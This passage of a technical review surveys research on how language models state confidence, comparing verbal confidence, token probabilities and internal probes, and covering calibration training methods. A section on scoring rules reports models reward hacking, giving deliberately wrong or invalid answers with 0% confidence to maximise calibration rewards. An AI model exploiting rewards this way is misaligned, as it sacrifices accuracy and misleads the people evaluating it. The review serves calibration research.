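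Instruction tuning made logit-based confidence better at ranking answers but worse calibrated, as the other studies would suggest. It generally improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it made stated confidence worse. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two sample answers with confidences of 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. These samples may have kept the base models' numbers near the middle of the scale, where they were less overconfident. The multilingual prompt for percentages contained no sample number, and the base models given that prompt may have struggled with the format.

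### Which measure separates right from wrong

For finding wrong answers, the most important property of a confidence measure is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that token probabilities do this clearly better than stated confidence in models including GPT-4o, Gemma and DeepSeek. In text classification, however, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that stated numbers did better.

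| Comparison | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | 0.53–0.60 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.623 |
| Kim and Kang, after the bare question | 0.702 | 0.568 |
| Kim and Kang, after the original prompt | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, free answers | 0.564 (hedges) | 0.554 |

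*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that token probability separated right from wrong answers better than confidence expressed in words, on every dataset when results were averaged over five models. Token probabilities probably rank answers somewhat better than stated confidence does when they are taken from the prompt that produced the answer. But this advantage is too small and too dependent on the task to justify treating token probabilities as the model's true confidence.

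The two measures also contain partly different information. In the first study in the table, each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, beyond what the other could predict. Stated confidence should have added little if it were only a degraded version of token probability.

### Why token probability is not a clean standard

A language model splits the probability of a correct answer among its paraphrases, and rare wordings get smaller shares. It also splits probability among different correct answers. If a model has to name a prime number below ten, it might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each. All four are correct, so it should state 100% confidence in whichever one it gives, even though that answer's token probability is 0.25.

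The way one combines the tokens matters too. Multiplying the token probabilities in the Suez example gave 0.86. To avoid penalising long answers, many researchers instead use the geometric mean:

$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

This gives 0.92 for the same answer. But the geometric mean can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose nine of a sentence's ten tokens are predictable words with a probability of 0.99 each, and the other is the year, with a probability of 0.30. The product is 0.27, and the geometric mean is 0.88. A stated confidence of 30% would look about right compared with the product but far too low compared with the geometric mean.

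Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems because the answer is a single letter, but the option probabilities still depend on the prompt. In the multilingual study, the average calibration error of these probabilities was 0.11 when models gave only a letter and 0.28 when they added a hedge after seeing worked examples. A model may also assign a higher probability to starting its reply with a word that is not among the options. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) lists this among the limits of using token probabilities as confidence. Rescaling the option probabilities to sum to one hides the problem, since probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.75 and 0.25.

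Post-training changes the token probabilities against which stated confidence is compared. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsens calibration even when it improves accuracy. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, average logit-based confidence was between 0.57 and 0.60 in base models and about 0.88 in tuned ones, although the tuned models were slightly less accurate. Suppose a model states 90% confidence both before and after tuning, while its logit-based confidence rises from 60% to 88%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to two, but the stated number is no more accurate than before.

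Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang replaced the models' answers to TriviaQA questions with correct answers in two forms, such as a person's usual name and a listed alias. On average, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the usual form. Across all four question sets, their confidence in correct answers was only about six points higher than in another model's plausible wrong answers.

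A gap between stated confidence and token probabilities can therefore come from paraphrases, answer length, the prompt, post-training or heaping from any cause, so it doesn't show that a stock phrase biased the number. Stronger evidence would be an excess of the numbers that stock phrases contain, such as 50 or 99, among answers with the same logit-based confidence. The two studies that measured correlation most directly could not have found an excess of 99s, because one used a scale from 0 to 10 and the other used only two words. Token probabilities also leave out some of the information about stated confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found in activations.

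## What probes find inside the model

Token probabilities show only what a model is likely to write next. To find out whether a stated 95% reflects the model's estimate of whether its answer is right, researchers have to examine the model's activations. Five studies from 2026 did so, and two seem to contradict each other. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence draws on an evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that it is largely unrelated to the model's internal signal of accuracy.

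### Reading activations and changing them

Attention carries information to a token from earlier tokens but never from later ones. A researcher can therefore ask what information is present at a particular token and layer.

A linear probe predicts a quantity $y$, such as whether the answer is right, from the activations $h$:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The researcher fits the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, if a model is unusually good at geography, a probe could predict which answers are correct by detecting geography questions, even if a question's subject had no effect on the confidence the model states.

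To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In steering, they add a direction $v$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The direction is usually the average activation for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones. If adding it to the model's activations makes the model state higher confidence in the same answer, the direction affects the stated confidence.

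Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the Suez example, a researcher could scramble the tokens of "1869", so that the model can no longer judge its answer, and then restore the original activation at a single token. If the original confidence returns, that activation held enough information to produce it. Noising replaces an activation with an average over many questions, to test whether the model needs the specific information there.

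Attention blocking stops one token from drawing on another, which helps to trace the route that information takes through the text.

### From the answer to the stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods, mainly on Google's 62-layer Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

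Two tokens in the prompt mattered. One is the line break just after the answer. It comes before any mention of confidence, so the activations there cannot depend on the request for it. The other is the colon after the final word "Confidence", where the model generates its reply.

To find a steering direction, the researchers compared 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just be separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence, with the largest effect at layers 21–25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30–35, and steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

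Patching also suggested that the line break carries information about confidence. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, stated confidence dropped to the lowest phrase. Restoring the line break's activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none. Most of the information must therefore also travel by other routes, which restoring one token at one layer does not reopen.

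The researchers then replaced the activation at the line break with the one from another question. An activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence in an answer it had been sure of, and the reverse swap raised it, although the prompt's question and answer stayed the same. Control swaps between answers with similar confidence did not produce these shifts. The activation at the line break therefore contains information about confidence, not only about the answer's content.

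The researchers used attention blocking to show how the information travels, with a much shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Replies that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Colon to the question and answer | about 10% | no effect beyond the control |
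| Colon to an irrelevant token (control) | about 10% | – |

The model apparently stores information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it at the colon, when it has to state its confidence. But about four in five replies stayed the same when the researchers blocked one of these connections. The method also misses information that has moved on at an earlier layer. In the longer prompt with ten phrases, blocking the direct connection from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could take other routes through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

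These experiments are the strongest evidence against the theory that stated confidence is only a stock phrase. If the request for confidence merely triggered a habitual reply, activations from before the request could not raise or lower the stated confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared this stored information with token probabilities. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in stated confidence that a prediction accounts for. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities (the average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10%. The researchers then added the activations at the line break and calculated the gain:

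$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{activations and token probabilities}} - R^2_{\text{token probabilities}}$$

The gain was 38 percentage points at layer 40, so the two sources together explained about 48% of the variation. This figure depends on how one fits the probe. With a different penalty on large weights, activations at the line break alone explained about 75%.

Even with the extra information, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored information as a "richer evaluation" of the answer, but some of it could reflect features that have little to do with whether the answer is right, such as a familiar subject or wording.

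Probes could predict stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching at that token had no effect. A successful probe alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information when it states its confidence.

Most of this evidence comes from prompts whose answer formats don't let a model write 50, 95, 99 or 100, the numbers in stock phrases. The main steering, patching and swap experiments and the comparison of 10% with 38% used the ten phrases, and the blocking test in the table used single digits.

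Kumaran and colleagues repeated steering, patching, noising and swapping in Gemma with a 0–100 scale and again found effects at the line break and the colon. The stored information therefore influences numbers as well as phrases. They measured how far the number moved and whether its first digit changed, but did not separately examine the second digit, which is where 95 and 94 differ.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and partly in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. Adding noise at the line break had no effect in Magistral, probably because the reasoning text contained the same information. Kumaran and colleagues did not test instructions such as "respond confidently", so it is unclear whether they would change the stored evaluation or only the words the model finally chooses.

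### Stated and logit-based confidence in the same activations

In a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and a partly different team tested whether models act on their confidence. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 four-option questions. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

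Steering had a large effect on whether the model answered or declined. For Gemma, the researchers built a direction from cases where the model strongly preferred answering to declining and cases where it preferred answering only slightly. Steering strongly against this direction made Gemma decline 66.5% of questions, and steering strongly along it reduced the share to 7.0%.

Stated confidence, again one of ten phrases, correlated with logit-based confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered to find out why.

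| | Stated confidence | Logit-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the activations | 39% | 58% |
| Gain from adding the activations to the other measure | 27 points | 45 points |
| Gain from adding the other measure to the activations | less than 0.3 points | less than 0.3 points |

The activations contained nearly all the information that each measure gives about the other, and much more about each. The researchers conclude that stated and logit-based confidence each reflect part of the same internal information and are partly independent of each other. The figures imply that logit-based confidence alone explained about 12% of the variation in stated confidence, close to the 10% in the trivia experiment.

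This part of the study relies on probes. The steering experiment measured logit-based confidence and whether the model declined to answer, so it does not show that the same direction also controls stated confidence.

One result seems to conflict with the trivia study, where steering just before the answer did not affect stated confidence and the activations at that point explained only about 20% of its variation. The type of question may explain the difference. In the multiple-choice test, Gemma had already read the correct answer among the options and could compare them, whereas the trivia text did not yet contain an answer.

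These activations did not predict correctness very well. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.59, while Gemma's logit-based confidence reached 0.62. A model's behavior can therefore depend on an internal confidence signal that poorly predicts whether its answer is right.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In one prompt, they asked the model only for the solution to a problem. In another, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

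One probe was trained to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state, and both worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

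Perpendicular directions can still give related readings. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the weights of the two probes and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together, the correlation between the readings is

$$r = \frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a}\,\sqrt{w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}}$$

Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still give correlated readings. If one probe reads only the first activation and the other only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but any correlation between the two activations across questions, such as 0.8, also holds between the readings. A cosine near zero between two directions is also common in a space with thousands of dimensions, because even random directions there are nearly perpendicular.

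Miao and Ungar therefore made further checks with ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, and found a weak but nonzero link between the two. The strongest correlation between the two sets of directions was 0.40 at one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power.

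Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship reversed when they asked for both a rating and a solution in a single prompt. The direction from low to high confidence then pointed partly away from the direction from low to high accuracy, with a cosine of −0.63 at one layer. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they asked for the rating first and say that they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem may have caused the reversal, rather than the reasoning.

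Steering changed the stated numbers considerably. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% with strong downward steering and 99.0% with strong upward steering. Miao and Ungar built the steering direction by comparing replies to the same problem with different notes attached, such as one telling the model that it was extremely uncertain of its abilities. This comparison deliberately excludes differences in difficulty. The experiment shows that steering can raise or lower the stated number, but it gives little evidence about what normally determines it.

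They then used steering to make the stated confidence match the accuracy probe:

1. The probe estimates the chance that the model will solve a problem, and a correction fitted on other problems calibrates the estimate.
2. The researchers measure the average confidence that the model states at each steering strength.
3. For each new problem, they choose the strength that should produce the probe's estimate.
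4. The model states its confidence 50 times under this steering, and they take the average.

| Model | Calibration error before steering | Calibration error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This is a large improvement, but the accuracy comes from the probe, which the researchers trained on the model's actual success rates. Steering only makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, which one could print directly. Averaging 50 replies also hides any heaping, because an average of 87 could come from a mixture of 80s, 90s and 95s.

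Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need but fail to report it. Their results support this for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rating problems they have not yet solved. Kumaran and colleagues asked a larger model to judge an answer already in the prompt, which gave it more to evaluate.

### Components that inflate the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. It covers two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. The researchers summarised the model's leaning towards high confidence by comparing two sets of logits:

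$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

The high set $H$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, the low set $L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of $c$.

Researchers took wrong answers that the model was confident in and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They kept the cases where this made the model much less confident, then estimated which connections in the network caused the difference.

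In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the difference, and removing them eliminated 75–79% of the bias towards high confidence. The most important components were mainly feed-forward blocks in the later layers. Eight of the top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets.

The researchers tried other replacement answers in Qwen to find out what these components respond to. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and Qwen had answered "architect".

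| Replacement | Example | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount in all four cases. These components seem to raise the model's confidence in its own answers, whether or not they are right. This fits the earlier finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models state higher confidence when a prompt presents an answer as their own.

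The researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence, so the result does not mean that the models ignored correctness in general. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different group of components, none of them in the original top ten. The models may have one group that favours their own answers and another that responds to whether an answer is correct.

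Steering against the components that inflate confidence greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But lowering every stated confidence would also help a model this overconfident. Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and converts its stated confidence to a probability with a fitted S-shaped curve, reached an error of 0.008 on half of the same questions.

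The researchers also tried two other wordings of the request in Qwen: "How sure are you?", which is close to the idiom "ninety-nine percent sure", and "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?", which is not. Seven of the original top ten components stayed in the top ten with the "sure" wording, and six did with the "likely" wording. A component that specifically produced the idiom should have depended more on the wording. This is only weak evidence against such a component, though, because the study does not compare which numbers the model wrote.

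### Forecasters with better-calibrated activations

The clearest case of a model's activations being better calibrated than its stated probability comes from forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict real events, such as where a court hearing would take place. The model read news articles, reasoned, gave an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained a probe to estimate the same probability from the model's activations during its reasoning.

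| 3,020 forecasts | Stated probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| AUROC | 0.758 | 0.756 |

The model was overconfident when it stated high probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The stated probabilities still ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, so they contained most of the useful information, but on the wrong scale.

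The probe was better calibrated partly because it was trained on forecasts marked right or wrong. A correction to the stated probabilities, fitted on the same forecasts, might have done just as well. In a separate test on mathematics, using a model already trained for calibration, corrected stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than a probe (0.125 against 0.143).

The gap between the probe and the stated probability was larger in two general-purpose models, which had no special training in forecasting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102, compared with 0.691 and 0.255 for the stated probability. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash showed a similar pattern, but the probe's advantage in AUROC was no longer statistically clear after the researchers excluded cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

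Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompts or added misleading ones. The resulting changes in the probe's reading and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.64 and went in the same direction in 84% of cases. Much the same evidence therefore affected both the activations and the stated probability, which would not have happened if the stated probability were a stock phrase inserted regardless of the question.

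### How a real estimate can produce a distorted number

The five studies are consistent with each other if a model has an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right and distorts that estimate when turning it into a number. For example, it might take 20% of the estimate, add 80 points and round to the nearest five.

| Internal estimate | Before rounding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86 | 85% |
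| 50% | 90 | 90% |
| 70% | 94 | 95% |

The stated confidence depends on the model's internal estimate and ranks the answers correctly. If a researcher replaced an estimate of 70% with one of 30%, as in the swap experiment, the model would state 85% instead of 95%. But it would still be badly calibrated. If the estimates were accurate, the 95% would be 25 points too high and the 85% would be 55 points too high.

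In this invented model, the components in *Wired for Overconfidence* would supply part of the fixed 80 points, and Miao and Ungar's steering would change that amount. The estimate has a weight of only 20%, so any other influence on the stated confidence, such as the wording of the prompt, could easily weaken the link between stated confidence and accuracy to the level Miao and Ungar found.

Overconfidence could also begin earlier, if the model's internal estimate is too high. The low AUROC of Gemma's activations in the abstention study suggests that at least some internal estimates are poor. No one has measured both sources of error in the same model with the same prompt, so it is unclear which matters more.

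These results are hard to reconcile with the view that stock phrases alone determine the confidence a model states. The internal estimate and the number prior may still act together, with the estimate determining whether the number is high or low and familiar phrases influencing whether it is 94, 95 or 96.

### The missing search for favourite numbers

None of the five studies looked for components that respond to a probability phrase, or that favour a number because it is common. Most of their measures could not have revealed a preference for 95 over 94.

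| Study | Form of the reply | What the analysis compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, main experiments | Ten phrases | Choice of phrase |
| Kumaran and colleagues, repeated experiments | 0–100 | Size of the number and its first digit |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Ten phrases | Level of confidence |
| Miao and Ungar | 0–100 | Level of confidence |
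| *Wired for Overconfidence* | 0–99 | High numbers against low ones |
| Sarfati and colleagues | 0 to 1 | Calibration and ranking |

The measure in *Wired for Overconfidence* comes closest to individual numbers, but 11 of its 12 numbers are multiples of five, so a general preference for round numbers would raise both of the sets of logits it compares and largely cancel out. In a model that writes one digit at a time, the measure also cannot distinguish 70 from 75, because both begin with 7.

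*Rescaling confidence* found that when a model states its confidence, multiples of five get most of the token probability. This is the nearest evidence at the output step, but it doesn't show which components produce the preference for these numbers.

Huang and Liu did find such a component for another task. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40, switching off one neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%, even when they reworded the request. The same neuron may not affect stated confidence, since Ansari found that tuned models avoid round numbers when asked for a random number. But the experiment shows that a small part of a network can strongly affect which number the model gives.

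Kumaran and colleagues also mention earlier research on neurons in the last layer that push a model's output towards or away from the general frequency of tokens. These neurons would be obvious candidates for the source of a number prior. Researchers could take questions on which a probe gives the same internal estimate and check which neurons raise the score of 95 above those of 94 and 96 just before the model writes its confidence. If the same neurons did this in unrelated text, general frequency would be the better explanation. If they did it mainly in sentences such as "I'm 95% sure", that would be the first internal evidence for a stock phrase.

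## What happens when the number preference is removed

If a model's preference for certain numbers hides a good internal estimate, removing that preference should improve calibration, ranking or both. Researchers have several ways to correct stated confidence, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

### Averaging over all the numbers

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged. Instead of taking the most probable number, one averages all the candidates, weighted by their token probabilities:

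$$\bar{c}(q) = \sum_{c=0}^{100} c\,P(c \mid q)$$

This can separate answers that would otherwise tie, as in the earlier invented example. But the prior still affects the probabilities, so if it favours high numbers, the average will also be too high.

The digit formula that Merdjanovska and colleagues used for text classification approximates this average. With Qwen3-32B, it cut the share of answers on the five most common values from 92% to 1% but barely changed calibration error or AUROC. Heaping alone therefore explains very little of this model's overconfidence. A general preference for high numbers could still explain it, because averaging doesn't remove that preference.

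Averaging helped more when low-confidence answers could be discarded. Mean accuracy across every possible share of discarded answers rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Asking the model four times and averaging the numbers it wrote did about as well (0.734) without access to token probabilities, but it took four model calls instead of one.

### Dividing out the prior

To remove the prior itself, one first has to measure it. *Calibrate Before Use* did this for text classification with content-free inputs, and the same method could work for confidence. One asks the model how sure it is of its answer to an empty or meaningless question, records the probability $P(c \mid \varnothing)$ of every number, and divides:

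$$\hat{s}_q(c) = \frac{P(c \mid q)\,/\,P(c \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \mid q)\,/\,P(c' \mid \varnothing)}$$

Dividing by the empty-question probabilities recovers the support exactly if the output is a prior multiplied by support and the empty question supports every number equally. The second condition is doubtful because 0 is a reasonable reply to a meaningless question. If the model therefore gives 0 a large probability and 95 a small one, the division would raise its confidence on every real question.

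The division also magnifies small errors in the measured priors of rare numbers. If the true prior for 87 is 0.002 but the measured prior is 0.001, dividing by it doubles the apparent support for 87.

A safer version would compare only neighbouring numbers. The model's internal estimate, whatever it is, should support 94, 95 and 96 almost equally. If 95 is 50 times as probable as either of the others, most of that excess must come from rounding or a preference for 95. Dividing out only the excess would remove the clustering on favoured numbers but leave any general tendency towards high numbers.

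Wang and colleagues use "confidence prior" to mean the numbers a model states on real questions before reinforcement learning. The distribution of these numbers can't replace $P(c \mid \varnothing)$, because it also reflects how often the model is right. Dividing out priors had mixed results for ordinary answers, so it may not help with confidence either.

### Training with a scoring rule

A third approach is to train the model to state better numbers. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty.

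The Brier score is proper. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $c$. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and about 0.36 if it states 95%.

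*ConfTuner* applies this penalty to the probabilities of all the number tokens at once. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the training minimises

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} P(i \mid q)\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$, so a model that is right two thirds of the time should write 67. The training needs only about 2,000 answers marked right or wrong, and no target percentages.

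Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score in reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), introduced the reward that Wang and colleagues later used: one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that this answer is right.

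Some proper scoring rules can encourage deliberately wrong answers when combined with a reward for right ones. Suppose the reward is $1 + \ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. A model with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.23 if it gives its best answer and states 10% confidence. It would get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

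In a toy game, Damani and colleagues asked a model to predict the next draw from five options. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic reward didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

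Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the Brier penalty is safe only if its weight is no greater than the reward for a right answer. They also found that models trained on practical datasets exploited unsafe rewards by answering some questions wrongly. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, which gives it less opportunity to exploit the reward this way.

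The table compares models before and after training with the Brier score.

| Method and model | Test questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConfTuner*, Llama 3.1 8B | Five sets | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| *ConfTuner*, Qwen2.5 7B | Five sets | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| *ConfTuner*, Ministral 8B | Five sets | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
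| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | Six other sets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Eight mathematics sets | 0.344 → 0.145 | 0.719 → 0.824 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Eight other sets | 0.469 → 0.312 | 0.657 → 0.694 |

Reinforcement learning itself did not cause most of the improvement on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the calibration error was 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50.

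Both measures improved in every row. The models may already have had a better estimate than the one they stated, or they may have learned something new about when they make mistakes, since the training showed them thousands of their own answers marked right or wrong. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that they had a good estimate before training.

Wang and colleagues saw no rise in AUROC during RLCR training, but on their test questions the trained model ranked its answers better than the original did, as the last two rows show.

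### Round numbers after training

The Brier score barely penalizes rounding. If a model's chance of being right is 87%, writing 85% adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty. Writing 95% when the chance is 60% adds 0.1225, about 300 times as much. Training should therefore correct large errors long before it replaces 85% with 87%.

The evidence is consistent with this, though few researchers count individual numbers. Wang and colleagues found that on a set of hard mathematics problems, the confidence stated by models trained with RLCR or either of two similar methods still clustered heavily at a few high numbers. Damani and colleagues report that their trained model used the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas the model rewarded only for right answers nearly always stated at least 0.9. But their charts group the numbers into wide ranges, so a preference for 0.85 over 0.84 would not show. *ConfTuner*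 measures calibration and ranking, not how often the trained models write each number.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its replies over the available numbers, and it would make such comparisons easier. *Rescaling confidence* reports values from 0.95 to 1.88 bits for its six models, which is like using two to four numbers equally often. Using all 101 numbers equally often would give 6.66 bits.

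Wang and colleagues reduced the peaks by fine-tuning the model on a wider spread of numbers before reinforcement learning. Their method, CalibSFT, works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives a success rate.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate and its own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, right answers get 0.80 and wrong ones 0.30.
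3. The researchers draw equally many examples for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence for all the answers, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

Adding this fine-tuning stage before RLCR lowered calibration error on the mathematics sets from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. The peaks also became flatter, but reduced heaping may not explain the whole gain, because the fine-tuning taught the model about its success rate as well as a wider range of numbers.

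A second comparison isolates the effect of rounding better. Wang and colleagues trained one version of the model to use only multiples of 0.05 and another to use every multiple of 0.01. On the mathematics sets, their AUROCs were 0.861 and 0.863. Restricting a model to multiples of 0.05 therefore barely harms how well it ranks answers, as long as it uses the whole scale. Calibration error was higher with the coarser numbers (0.121 against 0.086), but rounding moves a number by at most 0.025, so it can't explain all of the 0.035 difference.

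### What the training corrects

*ConfTuner* tests whether Llama already had useful information about the correctness of its answers. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a separate copy of the linear layer that turns the final activations into token scores. This gave an average AUROC of 0.656 and a calibration error of 0.131, compared with 0.674 and 0.108 when they trained the model itself. Most of the improvement therefore required no change to the activations, which already contained the information. The original model had converted it badly into a number.

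*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a similar change. Calibration training mainly affected the late step that turns activations into stated confidence. It moved many wrong answers from high to low confidence instead of lowering all the numbers equally.

A model can be bad at converting its confidence into a stated level even without a preference for particular numbers. After training on percentages with *ConfTuner*, Llama also did better when it stated its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", and its AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.651. The other two models improved as well. If the training had only removed a preference for numbers such as 95 and 100, the confidence they stated in words should not have improved.

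These gains are even weaker evidence about the role of idioms. A scoring rule penalises an unjustified 95 in the same way whether it comes from the phrase "95% sure", from rounding, from a reward for confident replies or from an example in the prompt. Steering a model's stated confidence to match a probe also improves calibration without showing what caused the error. To test the idioms directly, researchers could continue training a model on text in which people say "ninety-seven percent sure" where they used to say "ninety-nine percent sure", then check whether the model states 97 where it used to state 99.

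### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in one reply the confidence implied by ten sampled answers. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the method and the criteria for success in advance.

Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on its middle layer reached 0.837, so the activations contained much better information about which answers were correct than the stated numbers did.

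Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli marked the samples against the answer key, so this measure is a success rate, though the study calls it self-consistency.

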